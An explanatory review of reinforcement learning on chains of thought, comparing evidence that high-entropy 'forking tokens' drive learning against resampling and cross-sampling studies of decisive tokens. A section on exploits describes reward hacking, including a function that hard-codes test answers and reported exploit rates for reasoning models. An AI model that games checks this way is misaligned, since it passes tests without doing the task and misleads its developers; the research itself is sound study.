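# High-entropy forking tokens, exploration and reward hacking in reinforcement learning on chains of thought

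## How reinforcement learning assigns credit to the tokens of a reasoning trace

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought trains language models to reason. The model writes out its working on a problem, a program checks only the final answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes the working that led to correct answers more likely to recur. The working can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), many of which could have been different without changing the answer. Researchers disagree about which tokens matter. The disagreement is relevant to safety as well as efficiency, because the updates that strengthen good reasoning also strengthen tricks that fool the check.

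### Choosing the next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next position. Sometimes one token has nearly all the probability, for example when the model is partway through a long word. At other positions, such as the start of a sentence, "So", "But" and "Alternatively" may all be plausible, and each would lead the reasoning in a different direction.

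Token entropy puts a number on this difference. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define it at position t as

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary at that position. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one at 99% and the other at 1%. The entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. An even split between the two gives 0.693 nats, the most that two options allow, and complete certainty gives zero.

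Entropy is a property of the position, not of the token that appears there. Wang and colleagues point out that the same token can occur at two places in a text with quite different entropies. A low-entropy position can also produce an unlikely token. At the 99/1 position, one draw in a hundred produces the less likely token, and the entropy is 0.056 nats whichever token is drawn.

Sampling temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. At T = 2 the 99/1 choice becomes roughly 91/9, and its entropy rises from 0.056 to about 0.31 nats, while the even split stays even at any temperature. Too much flattening can make the text incoherent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports sampling at temperature 1 in the first stage of reinforcement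 learning but at 0.7 in the second, where higher values had this effect.

### A reward for the whole response

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check scores each response. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response gets a fixed reward and any other response gets 0. Earlier methods relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* checked math problems by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming problems by running the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the variant trained with reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, over the course of training.

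A rollout is one complete response that the model samples during training. Given some rollouts and their rewards, a policy-gradient method ("policy" being the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions) adjusts the parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the gradient as the average over positions of

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Aₜ

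Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the sampled token aₜ given the preceding text sₜ. The first factor is the direction in parameter space that would make that token more likely in that context. The second, Aₜ, is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

The expectation has to come from somewhere. In PPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues proposed, it comes from a value network, an additional model that learns to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. It is typically about as large as the model in training, and because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, it is hard to make its predictions accurate at every earlier one. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group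 of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take a hard problem and 16 rollouts, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1*. One rollout passes the check and earns 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, about 3.87, and each failure has −0.26. The same arithmetic gives very different numbers on easier problems:

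| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 13 | +0.48 | −2.08 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, and when every response in a group gets the same score, their advantages are all zero. *DAPO* (2025), which presented an open training system and an algorithm of the same name, discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The algorithm keeps GRPO's formula for the advantage.

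### One number for thousands of tokens

The formula does not depend on a token's position. *DeepSeekMath* sets the advantage of every token in a response to the response's normalized reward, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the uniform-broadcast assumption. In the worked group, the step that solved the problem, the comma after it, and a false start that the model abandoned two thousand tokens later all have an advantage of 3.87. Tokens with the same advantage can still change by different amounts, since the gradient also depends on how probable each token was to begin with. GRPO and DAPO both assign one advantage to all tokens in a response, but they weight tokens differently across responses. GRPO averages within each response first, so a token in a 10,000-token response weighs a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response, whereas DAPO weighs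 all tokens in the batch equally.

To improve credit assignment, *OPPO* (2026) proposes a token-level method that starts from the value of a partial response, which is the expected reward if the model continues from there. When the reward is 1 or 0, this value is the chance of success. The ideal advantage of a token is the change in value it causes, and these changes add up over the response to the final reward minus the value at the start.

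Suppose the model's chance of solving the hard problem is 6% at the outset and still 6% when it reaches the point of choosing a method. It writes "substitute", and the chance rises to 80%. That token should get a credit of 0.74, and the tokens that merely finish the sentence should get almost none. A decision point is a position like this one, where the choice of token changes the eventual outcome. This definition doesn't depend on entropy, which can be high when the model is choosing between two phrasings that lead to the same answer and low when it is nearly certain of a step that makes the whole attempt fail.

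Uniform credit still works to a degree because its errors average out over many rollouts. Commas appear about as often in failed responses as in successful ones, so the updates to them largely cancel, while a choice that tends to precede success becomes more likely. The updates are noisy, though, because an advantage that is constant along the response adds the randomness of the final reward to every position, as *OPPO* observes. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, calls the practice "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter responses. But responses have grown longer, and Zhang reports that they now range from about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

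The obvious remedy is to measure the value of each position directly, but this takes a lot of compute because it means sampling many continuations from each of thousands of positions. Measuring entropy takes almost no extra compute because the model already calculates the token probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy can match or beat updating on all of them. If this holds generally, entropy can locate most of the important tokens that sampling would find.

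### Keeping updates small and responses varied

Each batch of rollouts is used for several updates, so the model drifts from the version that produced the batch. Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping in PPO to limit this drift, and GRPO also uses it. A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction its advantage pushes it.

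This limit restricts unlikely tokens the most. In *DAPO*'s example, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a nominal ceiling of 108%, so the limit doesn't constrain it. The DAPO team's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. The difference compounds. If a token climbed exactly to the limit in every round of sampling and updating, it would need 22 rounds to get from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The *DeepSeek-R1* team set the clipping parameter to 10 in its first stage, far looser than either, and warned that low values cut off the gradient for a significant number of tokens.

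The DAPO team wanted the looser limit because its early runs with plain PPO and GRPO suffered entropy collapse. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses in some groups became nearly identical, which left few differences to compare. An older countermeasure is the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that grows with the entropy of the model's distributions. Schulman and colleagues included one as an option to ensure enough exploration. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a fixed bonus as notoriously brittle to tune, and Wang and colleagues object that it raises entropy everywhere, including at positions where the only sensible token is one that finishes the word.

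### Exploits and exploration

These methods all maximize the score from the check, which is only a proxy for what the developers want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In RLVR the proxy is the answer match or the test suite, and an exploit, or reward hack, is a way of earning the reward without doing the intended task.

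Suppose a model must write a function that returns the n-th prime number, and the tests try n = 1, 5 and 10. A program that returns 2, 11 and 29 for those inputs, and nothing useful for any other, passes every test without containing a method for finding primes. As Gui (2026) writes in *Coding or Cheating?*, training reinforces such behavior just as it would a real solution.

The *DeepSeek-R1* team used fixed rules instead of neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack neural reward models. Fixed rules did not eliminate reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but learned mainly from worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. All of their training after the base model differs, so reinforcement learning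 may not account for the entire gap, but it is the most conspicuous difference.

Good strategies, such as an elegant proof, and exploits, such as a hard-coded table of answers, also depend on exploration in the same way. A policy gradient acts on tokens that the model sampled, so a strategy that never appears in a rollout cannot be reinforced. If a strategy has a 1% chance of appearing in any one rollout, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing it; at 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%. Anything that widens the search, such as a higher temperature, clip-higher or an entropy bonus, can turn up more good strategies and more exploits.

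Once an exploit appears, its advantage depends on how many other attempts at the same problem succeed. If it is the only success in 16 attempts at a hard problem, its advantage is 3.87. If 12 of the other 15 attempts at an easier problem succeed honestly, its advantage is 0.48. Whether an exploit will appear during training at all is less predictable. According to *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI was not making progress with reinforcement learning and turned to training models directly on examples of exploits. The company Prime Intellect planted hidden keyword rewards in instruction-following tasks and found that training amplified even patterns that were almost absent at the start, though only slowly.

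So a single number per rollout strengthens both honest reasoning and exploits, without showing which tokens led to either. Which tokens contribute most to learning, and do exploits begin at those tokens or at others that a search for uncertain tokens would miss?

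## The case that high-entropy tokens carry the learning

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen group and Tsinghua University argued that high-entropy tokens, where the model is uncertain, drive the learning. They call these forking tokens because they see them as the points where a chain of reasoning can branch. To support this, they measured where a model is uncertain, then ran training that used only the forking tokens.

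### Where a reasoning model is uncertain

The team had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at temperature 1. They collected more than a million tokens and computed the entropy at each position. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions. If only two tokens were possible, the more likely one would have more than 99.8% of the probability at that entropy. Only 20% of positions exceeded 0.672 nats, which corresponds to roughly a 60/40 split between two tokens.

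For each token that appeared more than 100 times, Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all its occurrences. Words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", had the highest averages, along with words that begin a mathematical step, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". Word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. Most tokens fell between these groups and combined their functions to some degree.

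The kinds of tokens found depend somewhat on how they are selected. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly function terms and formatting, such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" appeared instead among the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability.

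To test whether the uncertain positions matter, Wang and colleagues generated text with one temperature where the entropy exceeded 0.672 and another everywhere else. They held one of the two at 1, varied the other, and recorded the average score on the two AIME sets. Lowering the temperature hurt the score much more at the uncertain positions than at the confident ones. Raising it gave far worse results at the confident positions than at the uncertain ones, and could turn the output into nonsense. A moderate increase at the uncertain positions improved the score.

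Some of this asymmetry would appear even if uncertain tokens didn't steer the reasoning. Lowering the temperature where the model is already 99.9% certain changes almost nothing. Raising it there does damage because a response contains thousands of such positions, and each is another chance for an error. At a temperature of 2, a wrong token that had a 1% chance becomes about nine times as likely. The experiment shows that randomness is tolerable at uncertain positions but not at confident ones. The drop in performance from lowering the temperature at uncertain positions is better evidence that they are forks, since the model still writes fluent text there and loses only variety.

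The team then tested whether reinforcement learning changes which positions have high entropy. They used DAPO to train the Qwen3-14B base model, which had not yet been trained to reason or follow instructions. The finished model wrote 16 responses to each question in six math benchmarks, and the team recomputed the entropy at every position using the base model and several intermediate checkpoints. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy under the base model and under the finished model overlapped by 86.67%, whereas two unrelated selections would overlap by about 20%. Entropy rose most where it was already high and barely changed where it was low. Training therefore appears to keep the base model's branch points and mainly change how the model chooses at them. If so, updates at the other positions might be unnecessary.

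### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues tested this with gradient masking. For each response, their objective adds up the following term over all positions:

1[Hₜ ≥ τ] × min( rₜ A, clip(rₜ, 0.8, 1.28) A )

Here rₜ is the sampled token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the rollout was produced, and A is the rollout's advantage. The second factor is DAPO's clipped objective. The only addition is the indicator 1[Hₜ ≥ τ], which is 1 when the entropy at the position is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The training code resets τ for each batch so that exactly the top 20% of the batch's tokens by entropy pass, rather than fixing it at 0.672.

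Masking a token removes only the gradient term that directly raises or lowers its probability. The token still appears in the text, and later tokens still depend on it. Its probability can still change, because updates from the unmasked tokens alter parameters that all positions share.

The masked and unmasked runs used the same settings: DAPO's clip-higher limits, 512 prompts per batch, 16 updates per batch, a cap of 20,480 tokens per response, and no entropy bonus. The training set, DAPO-Math-17K, contains about 17,000 math problems with checkable answers. The team evaluated base models of three sizes on six math benchmarks and averaged scores over 16 attempts per question.

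| Qwen3 base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | Gain | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +0.53 | +1.25 | +0.83 | +37% |
| 14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +2.99 | +5.21 | +4.79 | +61% |
| 32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.10 | +7.71 | +11.04 | +24% |

Discarding four-fifths of the updates did not hurt the 8B model and improved the larger ones. The 32B model reached 63.5 on AIME'24 and 56.7 on AIME'25, which in mid-2025 were the best results for any model under 600 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The two AIME sets, which consist of hard competition problems, account for about three-quarters of the total gain at 32B. The score on MATH500, an easier set on which the model trained on all the updates already scored 94.36, rose by half a point.

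As a control, the team trained the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Performance fell substantially, even though this run used four times as many tokens as the run on the top 20%. The exact size of the high-entropy group mattered less, with the top 10%, 20% and 50% giving similar results at 8B. At 14B and 32B, using the top 10% instead of the top 20% lowered performance slightly, and using all tokens lowered it a lot.

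Two further tests went beyond Qwen models doing math. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 32B models trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens by entropy outperformed the one trained on all tokens, although all three had trained only on math. The accuracy curves were noisy, so the team smoothed them before plotting. The other test used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1% of the training problems and often fell into repetition, so the team first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The version trained with the mask again scored higher than the one trained without it, but both scored so low on AIME'24 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing. The model had also just learned to imitate Qwen's reasoning, so this was not a clean test of another model family.

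### Why leaving tokens out might help

If the model has little to learn from confident tokens, that could explain why masking them does no harm, but not why it improves performance. Wang and colleagues propose that the mask preserves exploration. Average entropy stayed highest in the runs that trained on the top 20% of tokens by entropy. It was lower with the top 10%, 50% or 100%, from early in training until performance began to level off, and much lower in the run on the bottom 80%. A model that remains uncertain at its forks keeps trying different approaches, which avoids the near-identical rollouts of entropy collapse. On this account, the 8B model gained little because it lacked the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration.

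*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* suggests that forks could also explain why reinforcement learning tends to generalize better than supervised training on worked examples. Supervised training pushes each next-token distribution toward a single token and so removes alternatives. This explanation remains a hypothesis, as the paper does not include an experiment comparing the two methods.

The team's preference for clip-higher over an entropy bonus follows from the same view. They object that a uniform bonus adds randomness even where the model is confident, which could ruin the text, and the two-temperature experiment supports this objection. Clip-higher is more selective because it affects only tokens whose probability is rising fast relative to its starting value, and the team observed that such tokens tend to sit at high-entropy positions.

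*DLER* (2025), a study of training models to reason more briefly, supports the factual part of this argument. It found that the tokens the usual upper clipping limit excludes from the update are often transition words with low probability and high entropy. Loosening the limit lets these tokens contribute again.

The evidence that higher entropy improves scores is weaker. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several methods and tested it on benchmarks close to its training data. With clip-higher, the model had an entropy of 0.54 nats and an average single-attempt accuracy of 43.96%. With a method that adds an entropy term to the advantage, entropy was only 0.017 nats, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.54%. The clip-higher model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts (73.80% against 70.95%).

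*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides an even closer test. Its GRPO and DAPO baselines on the Qwen3-8B base model differed only in the upper clipping limit, 20% against 28%. Entropy collapsed in the GRPO run but stayed above 3 nats in the DAPO run from step 263 of 400 onward. Yet the GRPO run scored about the same or slightly better, with 83.3% against 83.0% on MATH500, 26.3% against 24.4% on AIME'24 and 18.4% against 17.7% on AIME'25. In the paper's pilot runs, long stretches above 3 nats were associated with lower final accuracy. These are single runs, but they show that high entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. If the mask helps, it may be for some other reason, or because it keeps entropy within a useful range.

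### A ceiling on what a confident token can carry

Information theory offers a separate argument for the mask that doesn't depend on exploration. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, start from the mutual information between the next token and the reward, which measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Given the preceding text sₜ, it can't exceed the token's entropy:

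I(oₜ ; R | sₜ) ≤ Hₜ

where oₜ is the next token and R the reward. If the next token is nearly certain, seeing it tells an observer almost nothing new, so on average it can't reveal much about whether the answer will be right. Half of the tokens in the Qwen3-8B measurement therefore have a ceiling of 0.01 nats each. The bound works in one direction only. A high-entropy token may carry a lot of information about the outcome or none.

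The bound also applies to each position separately. In a response of 10,000 tokens, 5,000 positions with ceilings of 0.01 nats each could together carry up to 50 nats, far above the maximum of 0.693 nats in a pass-or-fail reward. So the inequality alone doesn't rule out that the confident majority of tokens carries most of the information in small pieces, and only experiments can determine how much it carries.

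He and colleagues ran one such experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They divided tokens by whether their entropy was above or below the group average and whether the rollout succeeded or failed, then trained on one of the four classes at a time. In successful rollouts, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same average accuracy on AIME'24. In failed rollouts, training on high-entropy tokens gave about 1.5 times faster progress and a better final score. Training on low-entropy tokens helped early on, but the gains soon flattened out, which mostly agrees with the poor result for the bottom 80%.

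Zhao and colleagues directly measured how much the choice of token affects success, using the Qwen3-8B base model. At sampled positions, they tried the chosen token and its three most probable alternatives, let the model finish the response several times from each, and calculated how much the success rate varied between the branches. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy within a response accounted for 68% of this variation in correct responses and 63% in wrong ones, so about a third came from the other tokens. The estimate excludes less probable alternatives.

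### Longer answers and single runs

The average scores don't show that the masked model wrote longer responses in all 18 comparisons (three models on six benchmarks). This complicates the training results, because longer reasoning often helps on hard problems. On AIME'25, the 14B model averaged 7,056 tokens without masking and 12,060 with it. When Wang and colleagues raised the response limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training the masked 32B model, its AIME'24 score rose from 63.54 to 68.12. They did not compare the masked and unmasked models at equal length.

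Length can't be the whole explanation, because larger increases in length didn't consistently bring larger gains. The 32B model improved the most with the smallest relative increase in length, while the 8B model's responses grew 37% longer and it gained half a point. But the longer responses may come from something other than exploration. Zhao and colleagues also observed longer responses when they shifted weight away from low-entropy tokens, and they point out that low-entropy tokens include those that close the reasoning and state the final answer. Ordinary training reinforces these closing tokens in successful rollouts. Without that reinforcement, the model has less pressure to stop, so its reasoning would get longer even if the mask didn't improve the choices it makes along the way.

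Wang and colleagues also report no repeated training runs or error bars, so it is unclear how much of the gains is due to chance. Sampling 16 answers per question makes a finished model's score more reliable, but it doesn't show how much the score would differ if the training were run again. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain of 11.04 points at 32B means solving a little over three more problems on average.

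Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B base model with ordinary DAPO three times, changing only the order of the training problems, and found a standard deviation across runs of 5.0 points on AIME'24 and 3.2 on AIME'25. If two equally good methods each got a single run, the difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points on AIME'24 and 4.5 on AIME'25. The 8B gains are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the 14B gains of about 5 points could easily be luck. The 11-point gain at 32B is harder to attribute to luck, though nobody has measured the variation for a model of that size under these settings. Seventeen of the 18 scores rose, but the six scores for each model size come from the same pair of training runs, so they aren't independent.

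### What happened when others tried it

The most careful replication on text is *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 series on 54,400 math problems, with three runs per setting. The average score on AIME'24 was 19.98% when training on all tokens, 21.38% on the top 20% by entropy and 16.42% on a random 20%. All three high-entropy runs beat all three random ones, which rules out the idea that any sparse selection would do. The advantage over training on all tokens was only 1.4 points, and the ranges overlapped, with the worst high-entropy run at 20.01% and the best all-token run at 20.62%.

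Keeping a random 80% of tokens gave 17.40%, which is 2.6 points below full training. This drop is hard to explain, because random omission leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and should add little noise at that rate. It suggests that something besides the loss of important tokens hurt the random baselines, so the 5-point gap between high-entropy and random selection may overstate the value of entropy.

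Zhao and colleagues retrained the 8B model with the script that the Qwen and Tsinghua team had released. Training with the mask roughly matched DAPO on MATH500, at 82.7% against 83.0%, and beat it by about 6 points on both AIME sets. This comparison favors the mask more than the original one at 8B did, but its DAPO baseline was much weaker. That baseline scored 24.4% on AIME'24, while the original reached 33.3% with larger batches and, according to Zhao and colleagues, an evaluation at its best checkpoint. Their masked model scored 30.2%, which is still below the original unmasked model.

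They then applied the same 20% rule within their own DAPO settings, and the outcome depended on how the tokens were ranked. The original method ranks all the tokens in a batch together, so a long, uncertain and wrong response can keep most of its tokens while a short, confident and correct one may lose all of them. With this ranking, the mask did worse than ordinary DAPO on every benchmark. When they kept the top 20% within each response, the mask beat DAPO by about 8 points on AIME'24 and 9 on AIME'25, and came within a point of it on MATH500.

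| Training on math, AIME'24 accuracy | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7B, mean of three runs | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B, released script | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B, own settings, ranking across the batch | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B, own settings, ranking within each response | 24.4 | 32.2 |

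The run in the fourth row failed even though it also trained on the most uncertain fifth of tokens, which complicates the claim that a few important tokens carry the learning. The released script also ranks tokens across responses, but in smaller groups of 32, and it recomputes the entropy before every update. Its warm-up, weight decay and answer checker differ too, so the comparison doesn't show why one version worked and the other did not. Ranking within each response had its own drawback. At the end of training, the model trained this way hit the 20,480-token cap without giving an answer on 25.5% of its AIME'24 attempts, compared with 4.6% for DAPO.

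A related experiment supports the ordering by entropy more clearly. Zhao and colleagues propose a method that ranks the tokens in each response by entropy and gives them decreasing weight down the ranking, with the most weight on those with the highest entropy. This method scored 33.8% on AIME'24. A random ranking scored 25.5%, close to DAPO, and a reversed ranking, which puts the most weight on the most confident tokens, scored 17.6%. Each figure comes from one run, but the order is what we would expect from the original argument.

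Other groups have adopted the idea, some with changes. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) scales rewards continuously with entropy, so that low-entropy tokens still count, and reports better results than the hard mask in all its tests. *EARL* (2025) applies a mask to models that write code for hardware design. It sets the cut-off separately for each response because typical entropy varies from prompt to prompt. The training library ms-swift includes the mask from Wang and colleagues as an option, with one parameter that sets the fraction of tokens to keep.

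Most of this evidence concerns Qwen models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used the mask as a baseline on three models, all of them derived from Qwen, including the one with DeepSeek in its name. Qwen versions also differ from one another. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on tasks that involve operating simulated apps, GRPO and a similar algorithm led to rapid entropy collapse in Qwen3 models but not in Qwen2.5-32B. If the mask works by preventing collapse, it should help less where no collapse would have occurred. None of these studies independently replicated the large gains at 14B and 32B. They mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size at which the original effect was negligible.

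The clearest failure came on problems that included images. Jin and colleagues trained a 7B vision-language model on visual math problems, again three times per setting. Training on all tokens averaged 56.53% over five benchmarks, compared with 56.24% for the top 20% by entropy and 56.04% for a random 20%, so the choice of tokens hardly mattered. In a larger comparison with a 3B model, the high-entropy mask scored 1.8 points below full training. They argue that a model often becomes confident when it reads a value off a diagram, because the image rules out the alternatives, so a mask that keeps only uncertain tokens skips many of the steps that depend on the picture.

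## The case that uncertainty is a poor marker of decisions

Most researchers in this debate accept that a small share of tokens determines whether a response succeeds, but they disagree about whether entropy is a good way to find them. Critics of the entropy view instead test a token's effect by changing it, letting the model finish, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Finding decisions by resampling

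Two studies from late 2024 worked this way, before Wang and colleagues proposed their mask. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through single GPT-3.5 responses token by token. At each position they tried up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly. They called the tokens at these decision points forking tokens, a name that Wang and colleagues later gave to high-entropy tokens.

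Some of these points are easy to understand. In one question about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Others are surprising. In a math word problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by". The test found at least one abrupt change in 27% of responses to grade-school math problems and 43% of responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions.

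Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a response was to reach its end without drawing a token that would sharply change the mix of answers. The average probability ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks, partly because many small chances of drawing such a token add up. An alternative with a 5% chance can occur at a position with an entropy of only 0.20 nats, far below the cut-off of 0.672 that marked the top fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B. A mask with that cut-off would skip such positions, although together they may matter.

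The other study, *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), sampled 64 continuations after every token of wrong answers by Llama-3-8B. It defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded, provided that the success rate also stayed below 5% at every later token. Of 200 wrong answers, 199 had one. In one example it was the word "owed", where "paid" would often have led to the right answer. When the team blocked the critical token and made the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded. The critical token differed from the one that human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of cases on grade-school problems and 87% on harder ones.

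A third definition, from *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), starts from correct solutions and calls a token critical if every reasonable alternative to it leads to a wrong answer. How well entropy identifies critical tokens depends on the definition. Suppose a model writes the correct digit in a calculation with 99.9% probability, and any other digit would spoil the result. The digit is critical by this definition, but the model almost never writes another one, so this position explains almost none of the difference between its successes and failures. The information bound rules out near-zero entropy only where the random choice of token often decides the outcome. We should therefore expect entropy to flag many tokens that don't matter, and to miss mainly tokens that matter only if training or an outside intervention changes them.

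### Where training changes the model

Resampling every position takes a lot of compute. Another way to look for decisions is to compare a model before and after training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two versions trained with RLVR, one using DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO with tighter limits on how far the model could move. The team took each trained model's responses to AIME problems and computed the next-token probabilities of both that model and the base model at every position.

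To compare the two distributions, P and Q, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p ln(p/m) over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, when they have no token in common. The team counted values above 0.1 as high. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities change from 72% and 28% to 28% and 72%, the divergence is almost exactly 0.1.

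Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised training of the same base model on worked examples changed far more positions, so this sparsity is not a general result of fine-tuning. A token's identity is a poor predictor of whether its position changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models nearly agreed at the vast majority of its occurrences.

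The base model was already confident at most of the positions that training left unchanged. Which positions changed depended on the training method. SimpleRL mainly changed uncertain positions, as the entropy view predicts, while DAPO changed both uncertain and confident ones. DAPO's looser clipping limit appears to be responsible, because two runs on a smaller model with upper limits of 20% and 28% differed in the same way. This complicates the entropy view, since Wang and colleagues also trained with DAPO and the 28% limit.

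Even where the models diverged, training rarely introduced a new option. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token and only its probability had changed. About 5% of the new top tokens under DAPO had a base probability below 1%, and almost none did under SimpleRL. The team notes that these rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter for performance.

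### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether the changed positions account for the improvement, the team generated text with both models, a procedure it calls cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model writes the response, but the trained model chooses the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. In the reverse direction, the trained model writes and the base model chooses at those positions. After a set number of interventions, the model writing the response finishes alone. The team raised this number until accuracy roughly reached the other model's level. The counts below leave out interventions where both models chose the same token.

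| Test and trained model | Who writes | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
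| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Replacing 38 of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024, and replacing 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's erased all of SimpleRL's gains. Transferring the advantage of the much better DAPO model took hundreds of swaps. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps in both directions, so the improvement seems to come from many small decisions rather than one or two decisive ones.

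The base model's substitutes were mostly plausible, and a human reader would often consider them equivalent to the original tokens, but they still derailed the reasoning. Like the parenthesis in the GPT-3.5 example, this suggests that a token's meaning is an unreliable guide to its importance.

Cross-sampling shows that the base and trained models behave almost alike except in a small share of choices, and that those choices are enough to produce the difference in accuracy. Part of this follows from the design, because a mixture that uses the trained model's choice wherever the two disagree strongly has to resemble the trained model. The informative results are that few swaps are needed and that the base model can continue the reasoning between them.

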